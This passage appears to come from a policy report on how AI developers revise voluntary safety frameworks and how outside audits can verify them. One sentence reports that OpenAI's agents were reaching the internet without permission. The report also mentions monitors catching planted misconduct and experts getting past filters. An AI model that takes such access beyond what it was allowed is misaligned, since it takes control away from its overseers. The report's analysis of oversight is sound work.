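A comparison with the EU Code was more encouraging. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, which is evidence against the claim that the draft consisted of untried ideas.

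The two results are compatible, because a passage on a subject meets a much lower standard than a detailed commitment does. Different companies may also have documented different measures. If every measure had support from exactly five of twelve companies, the average company would have documented only 42% of the measures. The comparison covered a draft of the Code, not the final text, and does not show that any company complied with it.

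### When developers revise their promises

Developers can change a voluntary commitment just as it begins to matter. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left out those thresholds and the commitment to outside testing, and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

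The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework was also vaguer than an earlier one, which gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up. The third version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. It also let the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If several developers do this, each can lower its standards because another already has.

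Some revisions may correct mistakes, and a company's internal practice can be better than its published framework. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell a correction from a weakened commitment unless the company explains each change.

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its safety framework, which makes their timing easy to check. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it first applied ASL-3 that month. On 26 May 2026, it revised its threshold for models that could help produce new chemical or biological weapons, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Both changes may have been justified, but an outside reviewer should look closely at any change made so close to a release.

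Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further and removed the pledge that Anthropic would pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before they ended.
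- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost and difficulty.** One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. RAND described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

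Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Anthropic's argument is persuasive about the highest level of security, because a company should not promise something it cannot do. It is less persuasive as a reason to drop the pledge altogether. The pledge was meant for when safeguards were not ready, so the difficulty of building them is a weak reason to remove it. Uncertainty in the tests is also a weak reason, since Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

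The better argument for dropping the pledge is that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors, but that is a reason for a law that binds all developers. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company may stop some of its training anyway, but outsiders can't count on that.

The state laws that penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks only partly solve this problem. Anthropic has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a state can enforce only the legal document, a company can put its more ambitious promises in another document, which it is free to abandon.

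### What an audit can verify

SaferAI scores companies by auditing their published safety frameworks. Anyone can repeat such an audit, but it can establish only what a company has promised. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet without permission, which an auditor could have learned from internal alerts but not from the framework.

An adherence audit checks whether a company does what it promised. Anthropic reviewed its own adherence in 2024 and found several lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late, which was minor. More seriously, it had left some basic elicitation techniques out of certain tests, so the results could have understated what the models could do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it responded to the missed deadline in part by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

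Outsiders should audit developers' safety frameworks, but what they can conclude depends on how much access they have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The second requires more confidential information and covers the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

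This qualifies the survey's 98%. Experts may be right that outside audits are feasible, but no feasible audit can rule out deception by a dishonest company. A legislature that requires audits, as Illinois has done with effect from 2028, should specify what the auditor can see and should not present a clean report as proof that nothing is hidden.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that a developer monitors all its hacking tests could lapse when the developer moves the tests to a new computing system.

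Keeping auditors independent is also difficult, because a strict auditor may lose customers if companies choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that oversees the auditors. None of the twelve frameworks SaferAI scored included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Several contributors to the auditing paper work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could benefit from more demand for audits, but their proposals would make it harder for auditors to please their customers.

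Even perfect adherence doesn't show that harm has fallen. For the hiring tool, an auditor can measure at least some of the harm directly by comparing how often equally qualified men and women get an interview before and after a repair. The catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare for this. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of going ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%, so ten years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguard worked.

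Frequent harms are easier to study than rare ones. If a developer introduced a new fraud safeguard in some countries before others, researchers could compare the reported losses. They would have to allow for better detection, which can raise reported fraud even as actual fraud falls. For rare harms, auditors have to measure factors that should make a catastrophe less likely, such as how long experts need to get past the filters, how many planted cases of misconduct the monitors catch and how quickly staff stop a dangerous test.
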